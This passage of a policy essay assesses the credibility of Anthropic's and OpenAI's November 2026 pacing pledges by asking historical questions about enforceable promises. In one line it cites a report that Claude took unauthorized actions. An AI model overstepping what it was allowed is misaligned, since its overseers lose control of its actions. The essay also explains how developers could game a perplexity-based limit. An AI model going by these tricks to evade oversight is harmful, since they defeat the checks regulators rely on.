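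Finally, nobody will pay for a contract they cannot collect on. Suppose the true chance of a breach is 30 percent, which includes a 5 percent chance that a breach is followed by a disaster that destroys the market before it pays. Buyers will offer little more than $25 for a contract that pays $100, and the price will understate the danger most when the worst outcomes are most likely. Paying within days of the breach reduces this error, because any harm will usually come later. A contract on the catastrophe itself would be almost worthless, no matter how likely people thought it was.

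## A worked assessment: the pledges of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced three limits on its own work, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits for the whole industry. Outsiders have no market price to tell them how far to believe either company, so they have to judge from the terms. The pledges were five days old on 5 December, too young for anyone to know how they would turn out. The English record suggests six questions to ask about them:

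1. Can a stranger see a breach? Holders of Crown debt could, because their interest did not arrive.
2. Who must consent to a change? After 1688 the king needed the Commons and the Lords.
3. Does some power lapse unless others renew it? William III lost his customs revenue whenever a grant ran out.
4. Who punishes, and how much does it hurt? Lenders could refuse the next loan in the middle of a war.
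5. Do promise-holders or their allies hold a veto? The lenders' Whig allies usually controlled at least one house of Parliament.
6. Can an outside body stop the action? The Bank of England could refuse the king a loan that Parliament had not authorised, and the law required it to.

### What Anthropic pledged and what Amodei wants from Congress

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists measures Anthropic is taking and outlines laws Amodei would like. He describes the company's measures as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". He still thinks a general pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

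The most prominent measure is a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the delay. Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time, so it delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Amodei says no incident prompted this. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

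Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure safeguards keep up with development.

The third measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Anthropic adopts the pledge "as an experiment", and Häggström quotes it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Amodei said the waiting period could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

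The laws he proposes go much further, and it is easy to confuse them with the pledges.

| Subject | What Anthropic says it is doing | What Amodei wants the law to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Starting its next pretraining run in January instead of November | Government power to block training that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Release | Holding back new frontier models from general release until its filters improve | Compulsory outside testing, and government power to block a release |
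| AI research by AI | Waiting 14 days, as an experiment | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially |

Amodei also wants developers to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the new rules (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Outsiders can learn from these proposals what Anthropic says it would accept if its rivals had to accept it too, but the proposals do not bind Anthropic now. Häggström objects that the company should adopt the longer wait regardless of what others do.

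### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, appeared on the same day. Downes (2026), in a commentary on it, quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

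Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward on 22 November. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. A limit would bar developers from training a model whose perplexity falls below some number until they can understand and monitor its behaviour well enough.

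Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but thought perplexity alone was a poor basis for a limit because it covers only pretraining. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach the model to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer at the limit could keep making its models more capable that way, and the limit would give it a reason to do so. Kaplan also argued that perplexity is easy to game.

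Suppose, for example, that a model gives the right word a probability of one half in each of 100 cases. Its developer then alters it so that, in one of those cases, the probability falls to about one in 10³⁰. Perplexity rises from 2 to about 4, although the model predicts the other 99 words as well as before. If the limit were a minimum perplexity of 3, the developer could now claim that the model was well above it.

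Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a cruder version, in which a model never uses the letter Z. They expect auditors to catch tricks that obvious, but only if the auditors can read the training methods and data. Some cases would be unclear, such as a developer changing how it divides text into pieces. They still support the limit because it would slow development somewhat and the industry could improve the standard later.

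### Answers for each pledge

| Question | Training delay | Release pause | 14-day wait | OpenAI's proposed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a stranger see a breach? | No | Yes for a launch, no for the state of the filters | No | Perhaps, if an outsider does the measuring |
| Who must consent to a change? | Only Anthropic | Only Anthropic | Only Anthropic | Unsettled |
| Does some power lapse unless others renew it? | No | No | No | In principle, at each limit |
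| Who punishes, and how much does it hurt? | Investors, staff and customers; moderately if the announcement was false | Staff and critics; little, since many customers want the release | Staff and critics; very little | Unsettled |
| Do promise-holders or their allies hold a veto? | No | No | No | No, though rivals might |
| Can an outside body stop the action? | No | Only in Europe, after a release | No | Unsettled |

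The last column describes a proposal, so its gaps are not broken promises. But until somebody fills them, OpenAI has given outsiders nothing to rely on.

### What a stranger could notice

The release pause is the easiest of Anthropic's pledges to watch, because the company could hardly launch a new frontier model in secret. But outsiders cannot judge when the pause should end, because the pledge does not define "improve" with a number. The pause also covers only general release, so selected customers and Anthropic's own staff could still use a new model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported in August that the company had no plans to release a model it was using heavily for coding and producing data.

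The training delay is much harder to check. Pretraining starts on computers that outsiders cannot see, and even a confirmed start in January would not prove that Anthropic had meant to start in November. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computing power to the next stage, as it would have done anyway.

Kaplan's charts do not dispel that suspicion. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts, identifies three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November. The November model scores well above the best one the company has released. A developer that had just built such a model might have had plenty to do before starting another. The delay could still have been real, and Anthropic did describe other burdens, including work on security.

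The 14-day wait is the pledge least visible to outsiders. Only Anthropic knows when it finished training a model, whether that model "advances the frontier", and how its researchers used it during the wait. Because Anthropic announced the wait on 30 November, outsiders cannot tell whether it applies to the November model.

Evaluators inside the company, such as METR, may be able to see some of this. But Amodei himself wrote in September that, in Anthropic's own reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

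### Limits that end if nobody acts

Two of Anthropic's pledges work the opposite way to William's customs grants. If nobody acts, the training delay ends in January and the waiting period ends on the fifteenth day. Extending either requires a decision by Anthropic, which wants to get on with its work. The release pause is better in this respect because it has no end date, but Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough to end it.

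OpenAI's second principle has the right default. A developer would have to stop at each limit until it had demonstrated its safeguards, just as the king had to stop collecting an expired tax. But as Larsen and colleagues note, Pachocki did not say who would judge the demonstration. If developers judged for themselves, or moved their "evolving" limits whenever they reached them, they could never be in breach. Downes reads the proposal as an elaborate way of having no limits. That is harsh for a first outline, but it would be fair if the proposal stayed in this form.

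Such a limit would also become harder to keep over time. Developers would keep finding better training methods that they could not yet use. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company that broke the limit could apply all of them at once and catch up quickly. In the earlier inequality, G would grow every month while the value of other people's trust stayed about the same. Developers might therefore keep to the limit for the first three months but break it in the twelfth.

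### Who could make a breach expensive

Reputation has some force here. Many of Anthropic's staff must know whether the training run started, and another reader of StanislavKrym's post expected somebody to blow the whistle on a fake pause.

Anthropic's share listing adds a new penalty for lying. The shares rose after the announcement, so if the company had lied about the delay, investors who bought at the higher price could sue once the truth came out and the shares fell. American law is much more lenient when a company changes a plan it honestly held. The threat of a lawsuit therefore makes it more credible that Anthropic had delayed its training run, but gives outsiders little assurance that it will continue an experiment it may end at any time. Any damages would go to shareholders, not the public.

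California's law probably adds nothing, because these measures come from an essay by the chief executive and not from Anthropic's official safety framework.

Agreed limits would make rival developers enforcers. They have more expertise than any regulator and a strong motive to watch one another, but their natural response to a breach would be to cross the limit themselves. Lenders who refused to deal with a defaulting king punished mainly him, whereas four developers who punished a fifth by building more dangerous models would harm everyone else. The developers could also agree among themselves to loosen the limit, since none of them represents the public.

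Amodei's proposed laws don't exist yet, but they would improve several of these answers. An agency could lengthen the wait without Anthropic's consent, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release.

### Two or three days

Anthropic seems likely to keep its word about the training delay. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

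The figure is much smaller than six weeks because research continues during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, Anthropic can use everything it has learned since November, which makes up for most of the lost time. The waiting period has a larger effect because it recurs with every new model.

| Measure | Estimate by | Median or modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Lifland | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
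| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same milestones |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its results are not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep using the previous AI model during each wait, and that it would be only slightly worse. Häggström reaches a similar order of magnitude with simpler arithmetic. Holding back six more generations of models for 14 days each gives a delay of 84 days, even if no other progress happens during the waits. All these estimates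 assume that the developer keeps waiting throughout a period of very fast progress, when the temptation to stop waiting would be greatest.

A promise can be credible without being important, so a rough estimate of its value multiplies the delay it offers by the chance of getting that delay. If Anthropic is 95 percent likely to keep the training delay, the expected postponement is about 2.4 days. If the 14-day wait has only an even chance of lasting, its expected delay is still about a week. A law imposing the longer wait would have an expected delay of about 6 days even if Congress had only a 10 percent chance of passing it. Outsiders who care about delay should therefore focus more on the doubtful promises than on the most credible one.

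The training delay is credible partly because it sets Anthropic back relatively little in the long run. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be right about sales, since a product that arrives six weeks late loses customers. But the delay may still hardly change when several generations of research produce something dangerous.

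The six weeks also have benefits besides delay, since Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. If better security prevents one theft, the six weeks will have been worth far more than 2 or 3 days of delay. That depends on how Anthropic uses the time, which the length of the delay does not show. However, Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's September argument that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and none of the measures in the table comes close to providing that much time.

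### The smallest useful changes

The training delay is the pledge that most needs outside verification. Anthropic could let its embedded evaluators publish, without redaction, the date pretraining started and the date planned before the delay. Neither date would help a competitor much. Anthropic could also publish the criteria it must meet before the January start, so that the start depends on those criteria instead of a date. It has used something similar internally. In September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that teams reassigned to security had to meet exit criteria before they returned to their old work.

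That month Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. A list that applied to every later training run would meet that need better than another six-week delay.

The smallest change to the release pause would be to require a minimum test score for ending it. Anthropic could adapt the hacking test described earlier and end the pause only after the outside testers had published a passing score.

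The 14-day wait should no longer be an open-ended experiment. A promise to keep it for one year, and to announce any exception on the day it happens, would at least make it a breach to abandon the wait quietly. The pledge also needs to define capabilities research, because a team that uses a new model to clean training data might call that safety work. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) recommends counting doubtful cases as capabilities work and ignoring activities that need little computing power.

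*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) describes a bolder change that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests. The clock would start only when the developer releases the model to the public, so outsiders would know the earliest date on which the developer could use it to build a successor. Patel argues that a model too risky to release is certainly too risky to use for building a successor.

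The argument is not quite right, because a model that is unsafe to sell to criminals may be fairly safe for a small research team to use. The rule might also tempt a developer to release a model early to start the clock. But combined with Anthropic's present pause on releases, the rule would keep the strongest new models out of capabilities research until the filters were ready. That is a much stronger restraint than 14 days, so Anthropic would be less likely to accept it.

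OpenAI could strengthen its proposal without waiting for its rivals. It could choose a first limit, ask an outside body to measure its models on a text collection that the body keeps secret, and promise not to pass the limit for six months. The body would need access to the training methods to catch tricks, and the power to decide disputed cases. OpenAI has already given something up by publishing its figures, which Pachocki admits give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A numerical limit with an outside judge would require OpenAI to give up more, and outsiders could see whether it kept to the limit.
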